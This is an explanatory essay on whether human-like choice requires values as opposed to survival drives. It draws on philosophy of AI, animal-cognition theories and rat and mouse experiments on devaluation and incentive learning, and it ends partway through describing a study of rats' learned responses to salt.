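# Whether human-like choice requires values, and how valuing differs from survival drives

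## The argument that human choice depends on values

Philosophers and psychologists often divide human motives into drives and values. A drive is a motivating state, such as hunger or thirst, that arises from a bodily need and persists regardless of what the person judges to be good. A value, in the loosest use of the word, is something that a person holds to be good or worth pursuing. The two usually don't conflict, since most hungry people see nothing wrong with eating, but they do in someone who fasts for a cause, who is hungry but judges it better not to eat.

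A woman is on the second day of a fast in protest at a new prison law. Her decision to fast has not made her less hungry, and if a friend puts a bowl of soup in front of her, she will want it. She leaves it because she thinks the protest matters more. No argument about prison law will remove her hunger, which comes from her body's need for food, but an argument could remove her opposition to the law, which comes at least partly from thinking about it. If the friend convinced her that the law protects prisoners, she would have no more reason to fast, and she would eat the soup.

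Some people argue that a system without values could not choose as humans do. They reason that people choose by assigning value to their options and can revise what they value, whereas survival drives push behaviour regardless of what the agent values. The argument relies on an old distinction between kinds of motive. Plato separated appetite from reason, and the philosopher Gary Watson separated wanting from valuing in 1975. The distinction was applied to artificial intelligence much later.

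### Campolo's account of drives and values

Michele Campolo, who researches AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems act well, or as people intend), set out most of the premises in a short January 2023 forum post, *On value in humans, other animals, and AI*. The post makes three main points about what goes on in a mind before it acts.

Human mental content can be abstract. A dog has some idea of its owner, but probably no idea of most of its owner's beliefs. People can combine and generalise their ideas much more freely, and Campolo thinks this is how they come to have mathematics, religion and ethics.

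Another premise is that some mental content drives behaviour, in the sense that it changes what a person sets out to do. Hunger does this. Seeing an obstacle changes how a person carries out a plan, but rarely what the plan is for. Mental content can drive behaviour without being conscious, as when someone reaches for a glass of water before noticing any thirst.

The last and most important point here is that some of the content that drives behaviour changes with experience and reflection. Campolo sorts this content into two categories. Innate drives such as hunger and thirst are mostly fixed and work similarly in other animals. Unless their body or mind changes drastically, a person will keep feeling hunger and acting on it nearly every day. The other category is whatever a person recognises as valuable, worth doing, better than the alternatives or simply good, and this can change. For example,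 a philosopher may revise her beliefs about ethics and act on the new ones, or a believer may stop praying after deciding that the idea of a god does not fit with everything else he knows. The category also includes ordinary things, such as the items on a shopping list, which seemed worth buying when the shopper wrote it. Campolo uses the word "drive" for both categories, which is a little confusing. Reserving it for innate drives like hunger makes the two easier to tell apart.

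Campolo offers these points as descriptions of ordinary life and cites no experiments for them. Campolo would say that people do not simply stimulate the reward systems of their own brains because what they consider valuable competes with their other drives when they select an action. The fasting woman fits this account, since her hunger and her politics both affect whether she eats the soup.

Campolo thinks that perception explains most of what other animals do, without assuming that they reflect or have an abstract concept of value. AI systems learn from experience, but designers, programmers or users choose their tasks for them. The systems do not choose those tasks by reflecting on what is worth doing.

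Campolo regards this as a fact about how engineers currently build AI, and hopes they will change it. A follow-up from December 2023, *Free agents*, sketches how they might. The designer gives an agent an initial evaluation, a function that assigns a number to each state of the world, and the agent tends to move towards states with higher numbers. The agent also learns to perform "mental actions", small steps of reasoning in a private workspace, and the results can change the numbers. Campolo sees the same pattern in people. Evolution sets their first evaluation, which they feel as pleasure and pain, and reasoning later revises it.

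An ordinary AI system, which optimises a measure its designer picked, has no such route to understanding good and bad. *Free agents* applies this point even to a system that perfectly obeys a rule against harming humans, because its good behaviour would still depend on the designer's understanding rather than its own.

### The argument in steps

With these premises in hand, one can state a stronger argument than any that Campolo makes:

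1. Human-like choice weighs unlike options against each other and changes after reflection.
2. Choosing in this way requires assigning value to the options.
3. Survival drives assign no value, and values do not alter them.
4. So an agent with drives alone cannot choose as people do.
5. Artificial systems have no values of their own.
6. So artificial systems cannot choose as people do.

"Unlike options" in step 1 means options that differ in kind and not just in amount, such as a bowl of soup and a political protest. Choosing the larger of two bowls of soup is fairly easy to explain. But to choose between soup and a protest, the woman seems to need to compare the worth of each, which is the idea behind step 2.

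Step 3 claims that hunger assigns no value to anything and that values do not alter hunger. Here "alter" should be taken to cover the feeling of hunger, but not its effect on action. The woman still feels hungry, but her convictions keep her hunger from determining what she does. Campolo's remark that drives are mostly fixed is about the feeling, so it is compatible with values often overriding drives in determining how a person acts.

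In step 4, an agent "with drives alone" is one whose behaviour is controlled entirely by drives or reflexes that evolved or were built to keep it in existence. A simple example is a robot that heads for its charger when its battery runs low and otherwise sits still.

Of the two conclusions, only step 4 depends on the claim about survival drives. Step 6 depends on what human-like choice requires (steps 1 and 2) and on what artificial systems lack (step 5). So someone could decide that hunger does assign value, give up step 4, and still believe that machines cannot choose as people do.

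The reasoning that leads to step 6 also has two gaps. The first concerns the phrase "of their own". A chess program assigns a number to every position it considers, so in some sense it assigns value to its options, even though people gave it the aim of winning. Step 2 requires only that the chooser assign value. To reach step 6, a defender has to add that the values must be the chooser's own, and explain what makes them so.

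The second gap is the move from "do not" to "cannot". Observations of the AI systems of 2023 can support the claim that those systems did not choose as people do, but concluding that no artificial system could requires a further reason. Campolo gives none, and neither do others who want reflective machines. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result. This proposal would be pointless if step 5 described a permanent limit.

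### Four meanings of "value"

The word "value" does a lot of work in these steps, and it has at least four meanings that matter here.

Value can mean the worth that a chooser assigns to an option, which is roughly what economists and decision theorists usually mean by it. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, describes two precise versions. In utility theory, an agent prefers one of any two options or ranks them equally, and if its preferences are consistent enough, numbers can represent them. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards, the value of a state is the reward that the agent can expect to collect from then on, given how it will act. A street that leads to a bakery has value in this sense for a hungry person, even if the street itself has no food. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, in *On Valence*, reports a growing view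 that humans and other animals make intuitive decisions by comparing options on a single scale of felt pleasantness and unpleasantness. If that is right, assigning worth to options does not take much reflection.

"Value" can also mean a judgement that something is good or worth pursuing, such as the fasting woman's judgement about her protest. Such a judgement can be mistaken. Whether anything is good independently of people's judgements is a separate question, which Krude sets aside in a 2025 thesis to study "valuation", the process by which things come to matter to people and other living beings. Valuation is broader than judgement, because food can matter to an animal that never judges anything to be good.

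A third use is for guiding values, lasting commitments such as honesty or loyalty that, unlike single judgements, apply across many situations. People usually mean these when they talk about "my values". The woman, for example, may judge this fast to be worthwhile because she has cared about the treatment of prisoners for twenty years. Sotala's preliminary hypothesis is that guiding values form when a person repeatedly finds certain kinds of situation rewarding, forms a concept that covers them, and comes to value what the concept stands for in its own right.

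Finally, "value" can mean what is good for a living thing, whether or not it has an opinion, as water is good for a plant. This meaning is the closest to survival, and it underlies the novelist Ayn Rand's question of whether man needs values at all.

In the example of the bowl of soup, the first claim in step 3, that survival drives assign no value, is true or false depending on what "value" means. If value is a judgement that something is good, the claim is true of the woman, because her hunger makes her want the soup but involves no judgement about whether she ought to eat it, and she in fact judges that she ought not. The claim is false of her if value is the worth of an option, since her hunger makes the soup more tempting than it would be after a large meal.

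The other two meanings give less clear results. Hunger is not a lasting commitment, so it supplies no guiding values in that sense, but nobody would have thought it did. The soup would nourish her even if she had lost her appetite, so her hunger is not what makes it good for her, though she may still learn from her hunger that it is. Carruthers argues that pleasant and unpleasant feelings represent adaptive value, roughly what has helped creatures of that kind to survive and reproduce. For someone who has not eaten for two days, this is close to what is good for her.

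This matters because step 4 follows only if "value" means the same thing in steps 2 and 3. Step 2 is easy to accept if "value" means the worth of options, since comparing soup with a protest does seem to require some way of ranking them. Step 3 is easy to accept if "value" means a judgement, since hunger involves no judgement. But step 4 does not follow if the meaning shifts in this way, because an agent with drives alone might rank its options by how strongly its needs bear on each. A defender of the argument has to keep to one meaning and show either that drives give options no worth or that nobody could choose as people do without judging things to be good.

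### Choosing what people choose and choosing as people choose

"Choose as people do" is also ambiguous. A system can be human-like in result, by choosing what people would choose in the same situations, or in process, by using the same kind of weighing and revising that people use. A program could receive a description of any decision the fasting woman faces and always pick the option she picks, turning down the soup and ending the fast on the day she does. This program would match her in result, but it would not match her in process if it looked up her decisions in a complete list.

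The standard concept of preference in economics concerns only results. Sotala describes a preference as a function that takes the states of the agent and the world and outputs a decision, which economists can treat as a black box. This lets them model behaviour without knowing anyone's reasons, but it loses information. In a test called "Less Is More", children point to one of two trays of treats, knowing that they will receive the treats on the other tray. Three-year-olds often point to the tray with five treats and so end up with two. From the results alone, these children would seem to prefer fewer treats. A more natural explanation is that they want more treats and cannot yet stop themselves from pointing at what they want.

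How a choice is made can also affect the result once circumstances change. Sotala's example is American property law, which traditionally gave landowners everything above their land to an indefinite height. After the airplane was invented, Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision in 1946. Knowing why people had preferred unlimited ownership would have helped in deciding about airplanes, because one could then see that limiting the height took little from landowners and made a new kind of travel possible. A record of the preference alone would have been no help. So a system that copies past choices without the reasons for them may go wrong in a new situation, though how often is a further question.

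An older version of the argument comes from the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. According to Just Tech's summary of his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he distinguished deciding from choosing. Deciding is a computation that programmers can ultimately write a program for. Choosing comes from judgement, which includes non-mathematical factors such as emotions. Weizenbaum accepted that artificial intelligence might be possible but held that people should never let computers make important decisions, because computers would always lack compassion and wisdom. This objection is about how a decision is made, so it would apply even to a machine that gave the same answers as a wise judge.

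Steps 2 and 6 mean quite different things depending on whether the argument is about the results of choice or the process. If it is about results, step 2 amounts to the strong claim that no mechanism without value assignment could produce the choices people make. If it is about process, step 2 is a claim about how people choose, and psychologists and neuroscientists can look for evidence on it. Step 6, read as a claim about results, is a prediction that artificial systems will choose differently from people in at least some cases, and an experimenter could test any given system for this. Read as a claim about process, step 6 could be true even of a system that matched every human choice ever made, so settling it would require finding out how both the system and people reach their choices.

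## What an agent can do with drives alone

According to step 4 of the argument, an agent with drives alone cannot choose as people do. Whether this is plausible depends on how much such an agent can do, and it can do a fair amount without assigning worth to its options.

### Acting without comparing options

In the simplest case, one cue sets off one response. Cockroaches have hairs on their heads that respond to moving air, and a gust makes them run. Enough of these gusts come from toads and other predators as they strike that running is usually a good idea. The philosopher Kim Sterelny used this example in *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), and he calls such a mechanism a "detection system", as Spurrett (2015) explains in *The Natural History of Desire*. Browne, in *The Evolution of the Human Mind*, describes ants that carry dead nestmates out of the nest when they detect oleic acid,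 which decaying ants give off. The acid triggers the carrying directly, so the ant does not have to compare removing the corpse with leaving it.

Detection systems take few resources to build and run, but other animals can exploit them. Fireflies find mates by approaching a particular sequence of flashes, and some predators produce the same sequence and eat the fireflies that come.

An animal with several responses also needs a way to handle conflicts between them, and one way is for one response to switch off another. *The Descent of Preferences* (Spurrett, 2018) describes a sea slug that eats almost anything it finds. It would eat its own eggs too, but it releases a hormone during laying that stops it from eating. The slug doesn't need to rate its eggs as bad food. Stuart (1978) injected seven starved sea hares (*Aplysia*), relatives of the slug, with an extract that contained egg-laying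 hormone. They stopped eating after about 17 minutes, and their first eggs appeared after about 29, so the hormone had suppressed feeding before there were any eggs to eat.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in the early 1990s that whole robots could work in a similar way. His robots have layers of control, each of which links sensors fairly directly to movements, and under certain conditions one layer overrides another. For example, one layer might make a robot wander and another might turn it away from obstacles. When a wall is close, the avoidance layer overrides the wandering layer, so the robot never has to calculate whether wandering is worth a collision. It doesn't need a detailed map of the room either, since it can sense the room again.

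These arrangements work best when the same response should always come first. With needs such as hunger and thirst, the more urgent one changes during the day. An agent can handle this by acting on its strongest drive. When it is hungrier than it is thirsty, it looks for food and ignores water, and it switches once its thirst is greater. The agent has to compare the strength of its needs, but it doesn't have to work out the worth of its options, such as a particular meal.

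### Sterelny on drives and preferences

Sterelny thinks most animals manage with drives. On his account, a drive such as thirst signals that some bodily quantity has moved away from its set point, the level the body works to maintain, and often motivates the animal directly through how it feels. A preference represents a state of the world that the animal aims to bring about, and lets the animal reason about how to get there. Sterelny's clearest examples of preferences come from games such as chess and bridge.

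Sterelny asks what an animal would gain from having preferences about drinks if it could just act on its thirst. In many cases it would gain little, because the signals inside a single body tend to be reliable. A predator can benefit from deceiving a firefly, but the firefly's organs all depend on the same animal surviving and reproducing. None benefits from sending a false signal of thirst, and natural selection will tend to make the true signals clearer. If two drives conflict, a built-in ranking can determine which comes first. Sterelny concludes that a fixed hierarchy of drives is often good enough.

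In his blog post *Drives and Preferences* (2005), the philosopher Richard Chappell summarises what Sterelny thinks such a hierarchy misses. The strongest drive alone determines what the animal does, whereas an animal that acts on its strongest preference can still adjust its behaviour to suit its weaker ones. Chappell is not sure why balancing motives should require preferences, and suspects that Sterelny has partly made this true by definition.

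Social status is a more persuasive example. A monkey might raise its status by winning a fight or by grooming a powerful ally, and no sight, sound or smell is common to everything that raises status. Sterelny thinks a drive would therefore have no consistent cue to respond to. To pursue status, a monkey has to track its relationships with other monkeys and represent its goal more abstractly.

Papineau (2004), in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, thinks the contrast is less sharp. When sparrows find food in a place that looks risky, they call other sparrows to join them, which suggests that they are responding to the danger as well as to their hunger. Sterelny sees such behaviour as a sign of something more advanced than competing drives. Papineau would expect it in any animal, since an animal that can eat and watch for predators at the same time doesn't have to give up either.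 One motive has to win only when the motives call for incompatible actions, and that is as true of preferences as it is of drives.

Papineau also points out that many birds and mammals can learn to want new things. An animal that regularly passes a landmark on its way to food can come to find the landmark rewarding in itself, at least until the food stops coming. Papineau concludes that drives and preferences differ by degree, and that humans value more things than seagulls do mainly because humans can represent more things.

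The desire for social status may blur the line between drives and preferences. According to a forum post, *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, evolution gave people at least one abstract concept as a long-term goal, and people use their intelligence to work out how it applies in each new environment. If so, evolution can make people want something that has no fixed sensory sign. Sterelny could reply that such a motive is already a preference, but then some preferences are as much a product of evolution as hunger is.

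### Spurrett's reply

Spurrett argues that a fixed ranking of drives can be greatly improved on. He uses "preference" in a less demanding sense than Sterelny does, to mean any internal state that represents how much an agent can expect to gain from an action or situation. Such a state need not be conscious or represent a goal. An agent with preferences in this sense assigns value, in the sense of worth, to its options.

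Some of Spurrett's objections concern the claim that internal signals are reliable. Even without deception, signals can be hard to interpret. Artificial sweeteners set off receptors whose function is to detect digestible sugar. The response of salt receptors depends partly on how much sodium is already in the body, so the same signal can mean different things. To tell whether it is too cold, a body has to combine signals from several kinds of receptor, whose proportions vary widely across the body. On the human nose, cold receptors outnumber warmth receptors by about eight to one, but the lips have almost no cold receptors. Other signals arrive late, because they come from distant tissues or because the body takes time to respond to what the animal has done.

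Some of the signals are also misleading. Most large organisms host parasites and other small organisms with interests of their own, and even the genes in one individual can have slightly different interests. I expect Sterelny's claim to hold for most signals most of the time, but keeping track of needs is still not simple.

A perfect set of signals would not solve the animal's problem either, because an animal can know what it needs without knowing what to do. A cold animal can shiver, huddle with others or move somewhere warmer. Each action has several drawbacks, such as the energy and time it takes and the risk of meeting a predator, and several possible benefits. These are hard to compare because they differ in kind and in seriousness. An animal can survive mild hunger every day, but it dies if a predator catches it once. Spurrett compares this with chess, in which both players can see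 the whole board and still struggle to find a good move.

An agent that ranks its drives in a fixed order also cannot give up a little of what it ranks higher for a lot of what it ranks lower. If an animal always puts food before water, it will look for food even when its hunger is 1 out of 10 and its thirst is 9.

Dividing behaviour into modes, such as foraging, mating and defending territory, could make the ranking simpler, because the animal would consider only a few actions at a time. Spurrett accepts that many animals do something like this. But an animal still has to choose within a mode, as herring gulls do when they favour some eggs over others by size, shape and colour. It also has to switch modes at the right time, which depends on what it would gain and lose by switching.

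Brooks's approach has a related problem. A robot can look at a pond again instead of storing a picture of it, but the pond looks much the same whether or not the robot needs water. The water's value depends on the agent's state as well as on the pond. Brooks and others also worried that building and consulting representations would slow an agent down. Spurrett replies that representations of value can be very simple. In one set of experiments, monkeys chose between targets by looking at them and received juice as a reward. Before each choice, activity in the circuits that produce eye movements varied with how much the monkey could expect to gain from each movement. The monkeys already needed these circuits to move their eyes, so representing the values did not require a separate model of the world.

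### An example with two sites

An agent can lose out by following its strongest drive. Suppose an animal's hunger is 6 and its thirst is 5, and it has time to visit only one of two sites before dark. Site A has dry seeds, which would relieve 6 points of hunger. Site B has juicy fruit, which would relieve 4 points of hunger and 5 of thirst.

If the strongest drive, hunger, takes control, the animal follows the stronger smell of food to site A and ends the day with no hunger and a thirst of 5. An animal that adds up the relief from hunger and thirst at each site gets 6 for site A and 9 for site B, so it goes to site B and ends the day with a hunger of 2 and no thirst.

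Adding the numbers assumes that a point of thirst matters as much as a point of hunger. This puts food and water on a common scale, a single measure for comparing unlike options. Site B is still better if a point of thirst matters somewhat less. If relieving a point of thirst is worth *w* times as much as relieving a point of hunger, site B is worth 4 + 5*w*, which is more than 6 whenever *w* is above 0.4.

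As long as points of hunger and thirst matter equally, the two animals will always make the same choice when each site offers only food or only water, and enough of it to satisfy the need completely. This is because the relief at each site equals the need it serves. For example, if site A still relieves 6 points of hunger but site B is now a pond that relieves 5 points of thirst, both animals go to site A. The animal that follows its strongest drive will do slightly better overall if adding takes any time or energy.

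In a mixed environment, the better method depends on how often sites like the original site B come up. Suppose that adding uses up the equivalent of 1 point on every choice and gains 3 points whenever the animal faces the original pair of sites, but gains nothing otherwise. Then adding is worthwhile only if the original pair comes up in more than a third of choices. Spurrett similarly concludes that, in general, natural selection will favour preferences when their benefits to an organism outweigh their disadvantages, provided that evolution can produce them from the organism's existing design.

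The common scale cannot be a physical quantity such as calories, because the scarcest thing is sometimes water and sometimes time. Spurrett therefore thinks preferences have to represent something more abstract, which economists call "utility".

Rats seem to make trades of this kind. Spurrett describes a 1996 report by the neuroscientists Peter Shizgal and Kent Conover, who made rats choose between a sugar solution and electrical stimulation of the brain, which rats find rewarding. The rats' choices depended on how much they would give up by taking one option over the other, even when one option combined stimulation and sugar. It is hard to see how a fixed ranking of drives would produce this, although the stimulation may work by activating circuits that normally respond to food and other natural rewards.

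Shizgal and Conover concluded that orderly choice is possible only if an animal represents competing rewards on a single scale. Spurrett makes the weaker claim that such a scale is a good way to choose efficiently. Whether human brains use one is also disputed.

### Storing a response for every situation

The weaker claim is safer, because an animal could also reach site B without adding anything up. It could have a stored response for every combination of hunger and thirst, including "go to site B when hunger is 6 and thirst is 5". If each need has eleven levels, from 0 to 10, there are 121 combinations. A third need would raise that to 1,331, and these responses would cover only one pair of sites.

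The philosopher Armin Schulz thinks that desires serve largely to avoid such long lists of responses. *The benefits of rule following* (Schulz 2013) distinguishes drive-based organisms, which react by reflex, from desire-based organisms, which consult an explicit representation of what they ought to do. An organism that follows the rule "go where the total relief is greatest" can work out its response to each situation instead of storing every response. It can also adapt more easily. If thirst became more dangerous in a drought, it could give thirst more weight in the rule, whereas a reflex-driven organism might have to change dozens of separate responses.

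Working out a response usually takes more time and attention than reacting by reflex. Schulz, in *The Evolution of Representational Decision Making*, therefore expects it to benefit an agent when the right response depends on many cues, is fairly easy to compute and changes often. An ape deciding which coalition to join is a good example. Offers to join can come in many forms, and the best choice changes as the group does, but the ape may be able to choose well by considering little more than its own rank and the size of each coalition.

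Unlike Sterelny, Schulz thinks that representing goals benefits organisms mainly by helping them do the same things more efficiently, and that this benefit does not depend on letting them do anything new. When asked about this, Schulz accepted that an organism with only reflexes would struggle with some decisions about cause and effect, but thought that a sophisticated one could still mimic those decisions well if it learned quickly enough.

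Drayson (2018), reviewing Armin W. Schulz's *Efficient Cognition*, questions how Schulz measures efficiency. In one of Schulz's examples, an organism that represents its surroundings needs only 8 behavioural dispositions where a reflexive organism needs 16. Drayson objects that a reflexive organism does not literally store and consult a table of dispositions. Its reflexes use energy, but it is not clear how to compare that with the resources needed to store and process representations. This is a serious problem for the claim that representing goals is more efficient, because that claim needs a common measure for both. The objection doesn't affect the more basic point that an organism could make the same choices either way.

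That point counts against step 2 if human-like choice means choosing what people would choose, because the program that looks up the fasting woman's decisions assigns no value to anything. But nobody could list a decision for every situation a person might face, so in practice an agent would need a shorter method, and comparing the worth of options is an obvious candidate.

### Which animals assign value

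The sea slug that doesn't eat its eggs is more flexible than this one behaviour suggests. Researchers first explained its behaviour as a hierarchy in which some responses suppress others, but *Decision Making and Behavioral Choice during Predator Avoidance* describes later work in which the slug's choices depend on costs and benefits. Hirayama, Catanho and colleagues (2012) report in *A Core Circuit Module for Cost/Benefit Decision* that very hungry slugs will attack even mildly acidic seawater, which they find unpleasant. Full slugs turn away from food, while partly fed slugs may avoid a weak sign of food and attack a stronger one.

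Hirayama and colleagues trace these choices to the network of neurons that controls feeding. Hunger, taste and the memory of smells all affect how excited this network is. When its excitation is low, the slug turns away from a stimulus, and when it is high, the slug turns towards it. The same effect appears in a nervous system removed from a slug. When experimenters stimulate a nerve on one side, a hungry slug's nervous system sends out the signals for a turn towards that side, and a less hungry slug's sends out the signals for a turn away. Artificially exciting the feeding network can reverse the turn. Hirayama, Moroz and colleagues (2014) found in *Neuromodulatory Control of a Goal-Directed Decision* that serotonin, a chemical the slug's own neurons release, often reversed it too.

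It is debatable whether this counts as assigning value. The network's excitation combines need, benefit and risk into one quantity, much as a common scale would. But that quantity may only tip the slug towards approach or avoidance, without giving each of several options its own value.

Spurrett's evidence for other animals comes mostly from learning. An animal that learns from rewards becomes more or less ready to perform an action depending on what the action has brought it. Spurrett thinks this requires comparing expected and actual reward, and so representing value in some way. Researchers have found this kind of learning in monkeys, rodents, birds, bees, flies, crabs, lobsters and relatives of the octopus. They have also found it in cockroaches and ants, whose responses to gusts of air and oleic acid, respectively, need no values. So the same animal can assign value in some situations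 and react by reflex in others. Spurrett expects this mix, since comparing everything with everything else would be slow and use a lot of resources. For instance, an animal might rank its foods in some detail but flee automatically once danger passes a certain level.

Learning may not show that an animal values anything. Papineau notes that an animal can learn to press a lever when a bell rings without registering what the lever brings. It will then press even when it isn't hungry. This is a habit, a learned response that continues after the animal stops wanting its result. Experiments that change how much an animal wants a food can help distinguish habits from actions that depend on whether it wants the food now.

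If Spurrett is right, an agent needs very little to assign value. Spurrett's *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds* points to computer programs that learn which action to take in each situation by comparing the expected reward with the reward received. Some of these programs have no model of how the world works, and so nothing much like beliefs, but they still rank their actions.

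Spurrett suggests that a drive does roughly the same job as a preference if it represents how strong a need is, or how strongly the animal is motivated to act in some way. This is a problem for step 3, which holds that survival drives assign no value. A defender of step 3 could insist that true drives only trigger responses or suppress each other, but then few real animals would run on drives alone. The defender could instead accept that a hungry bee assigns value to flowers, and argue that the fasting woman does something more when she judges that her protest is worth going hungry for.

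## How bodily needs give things value

An experimenter can make a rat hungry by withholding food, and can separately measure how much the rat values a food by how hard it works to get it. The two measures do not always change together, so being hungry is not the same thing as valuing food. This makes rats good subjects for testing the claim that survival drives assign no value.

### Three ways to control an action

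How hunger affects an action depends on what controls the action. Rangel, Camerer and Montague (2008), in *Neuroeconomics*, describe a growing consensus that animals and people have three kinds of system for valuing actions.

Pavlovian systems produce a small set of evolved responses, such as approaching food or backing away from something painful. An animal can learn to make these responses to new cues. For example, a pigeon will approach a light that regularly comes on before food arrives.

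Habit systems can learn a much wider range of actions. They learn by trial and error, storing how good the results of each action have been in each situation, so they are slow to adjust to change. A smoker's desire for a cigarette after every meal is a habit in this sense.

Goal-directed systems predict an action's result and estimate how much that result is worth now. Someone choosing a dish at a new restaurant has to do this because they have no habit of ordering there.

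Rangel and colleagues warn that these categories may not match separate parts of the brain, and that researchers still disagree about how many systems there are. They also think that even a Pavlovian response must have something like a value, because other systems can interrupt it and it needs a value to compete with the alternatives. This argument is not conclusive, because the sea slug's egg-laying hormone stops the animal from eating without giving a value to either eating or laying. Better evidence comes from changing what a food is worth to an animal and observing what it then does.

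### Telling goals from habits

Psychologists use a devaluation test to find out whether a rat presses a lever out of habit or because it wants the food. They make the food less valuable to the rat and see whether the rat keeps pressing.

*Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes the first such result, from 1981. Adams and Dickinson taught hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then gave one group pellets followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which made the rats ill, and gave another group the pellets and the illness at separate times. The first group came to eat fewer pellets, and also pressed the lever less when the rats returned to it.

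The lever delivered no pellets in this final test. If it had, the rats could have stopped pressing simply because each press now brought something nasty. Without pellets, they had to rely on what they had already learned about the lever and the pellets, so their pressing must have depended on what they expected it to bring and how much they now valued that outcome.

Experimenters can also devalue a food by letting a rat eat its fill, but this may reduce its appetite for everything. Griffiths, Morris and Balleine (2014), in *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits*, describe a way around this. Rats learn two actions that earn different foods, then eat their fill of one. Given a choice between the actions, again with no food on offer, they prefer the one that earned the other food. A general loss of appetite would have reduced both actions.

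Goal-directed action also depends on knowing what one's actions cause. In another experiment that Griffiths and colleagues describe, rats pressed a lever for one food and pulled a chain for another. The experimenters then delivered one of the foods just as often whether or not the rat performed the action that had earned it. The rats performed that action less, although the food was as good as before.

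### A change in hunger that pressing does not reflect

Rangel and colleagues illustrate goal-directed control with a rat that has learned to press a lever for food and has then eaten its fill. They say that its goal-directed system immediately lowers the value of pressing, while its habit system does not. But experiments by Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson in the early 1990s suggest that being full is often not enough for the goal-directed system to make this change.

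Burton and Balleine (2022), in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, summarise the main finding. Rats that learned to press a lever for food while hungry do not press less when first tested on a full stomach. They press less only after they have eaten that food while full. Likewise, rats that learned on a full stomach press more when hungry only after they have eaten that food while hungry. Balleine and Dickinson call this "incentive learning".

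In one version of the experiment, thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar solution in a single session and then became ill from an injection of lithium chloride. Some tasted the solution again before the final test, and only those rats pressed less. Balleine and Dickinson concluded that the illness had changed how the solution would taste, but that the rats had to taste it to find this out. Similarly, someone might order a favourite dish after food poisoning and discover only at the first mouthful that it has become disgusting.

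Burton and Balleine report similar results for thirst, warmth and sex. For example, hungry rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one for food pellets and the other for sugar solution. When the experimenters made them thirsty instead of hungry, the rats worked harder for the solution only if they had already drunk it while thirsty.

Some experiments had a different result. The psychologist Robert Rescorla found that rats performed an action less after the food it earned had been paired with illness just once, even though they had not tasted the food again. Balleine and colleagues think the results differ because of how close the action is to the food. In their own experiments, rats pressed a lever and then pushed open a panel to reach the food. The rats pushed the panel less right away, but they pressed the lever less only after tasting the food again. Rescorla's apparatus had no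 panel, so pressing the lever was the last step before the food.

In a test of this explanation, 16 thirsty rats learned to perform two actions in a fixed order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. After one session with sugar solution as the reward, half of the rats received lithium chloride immediately, and the other half received it six hours later, too late to connect it with the sugar. The next day, the first group performed the second action less than the other group did, but the first action just as often. In a further experiment, rats that tasted the solution again also cut back on the first action. So rats do need to taste the reward again, but mainly to cut back on actions that are further removed from it.

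In *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making*, Baltz, Yalcinbas and colleagues (2018) found incentive learning in mice. Pressing a left lever gave the mice access to a right lever, and one press on that lever delivered sugar solution. The mice learned this when they had gone only two hours without food. Eleven of them then went 16 hours without food, while five stayed on two hours. All of them received free sugar solution for an hour, about 30 deliveries on average, and the next day the experimenters counted their presses on the left lever for five minutes with no reward. The mice from the 16-hour group pressed more than they had during training (p = 0.007), and the others did not. The difference between the two groups was borderline (p = 0.05), which is not surprising with so few mice.

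A second experiment isolated the effect of tasting. This time every mouse went from two hours without food to 16, but only some tasted the sugar before the test. Those that did pressed more than the rest (p = 0.03), whether they had tasted it in the training chamber or elsewhere. Time in the chamber without sugar had no such effect.

The experimenters also reversed the change. Seven mice that had learned to press after 16 hours without food switched to two hours without food, tasted the sugar, and then pressed less than before. Eight that stayed on 16 hours pressed more. This part of the study shows that the change can go in either direction, but not that tasting was necessary, since both groups had tasted the sugar.

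### From a need to an assigned value

At least by the final test, the mice must have been using what they had learned about the sugar to decide how much to press. They had received the free sugar without pressing anything, and this could not have changed a pure habit because no press had led to anything new.

Burton and Balleine explain the results by proposing that an animal learns a food's value when it eats. Its need at the time affects how good the food feels, and the animal stores this as the food's value. They suppose that the brain does not connect the memory of a food directly to the animal's current need, so the animal later uses the stored value to decide whether the food is worth working for. A rat that has only eaten the food while hungry still has a high value stored for it when it is full.

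Another result from the mice supports this. Baltz and colleagues suppressed activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, while the mice tasted the sugar in their new state. Their licking still showed that a change in hunger had made the sugar more or less appealing, but the next day they did not adjust their pressing to match. They had responded to the change without storing it in a form that could guide a later decision.

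Young rats seem to need experience even to start looking for food or water. Burton and Balleine describe a study in which rat pups that were short of food did not look for any unless they had previously eaten while short of food. The same was true of water. Hunger may push an animal to act without at first directing it towards food.

If a drive can guide goal-directed action only by giving its object a value, then an agent with drives but no values could follow cues and habits but could not pursue a goal, as the rat does when it presses the lever. That supports step 4, which says that an agent with drives alone cannot choose as people do. But the rat's hunger helped set the value of the food, which counts against step 3's claim that survival drives assign no value.

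People may depend less on tasting. Griffiths and colleagues describe an experiment in which a red cross over a cue told people that the reward it signalled was now worthless. The cross alone reduced activity in brain regions that track a reward's value. Similarly, the fasting woman can change her mind about the new prison law without living under it.

### A need that works at once

A need can also change an animal's behaviour before the animal has ever satisfied it. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* credits the psychologist Frederick Toates with suggesting in the 1980s that how strongly a cue attracts an animal depends on the animal's bodily state at the time, much as food tastes better to someone who is hungry.

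Robinson and Berridge (2013) tested a case of this with 12 rats in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*. A metal lever came out of the wall with a particular sound, and then a tube squirted salt solution into the rat's mouth. The solution was about three times as salty as seawater, and the rats found it disgusting. A second lever came before a squirt of sugar solution, and a third came before nothing. The rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

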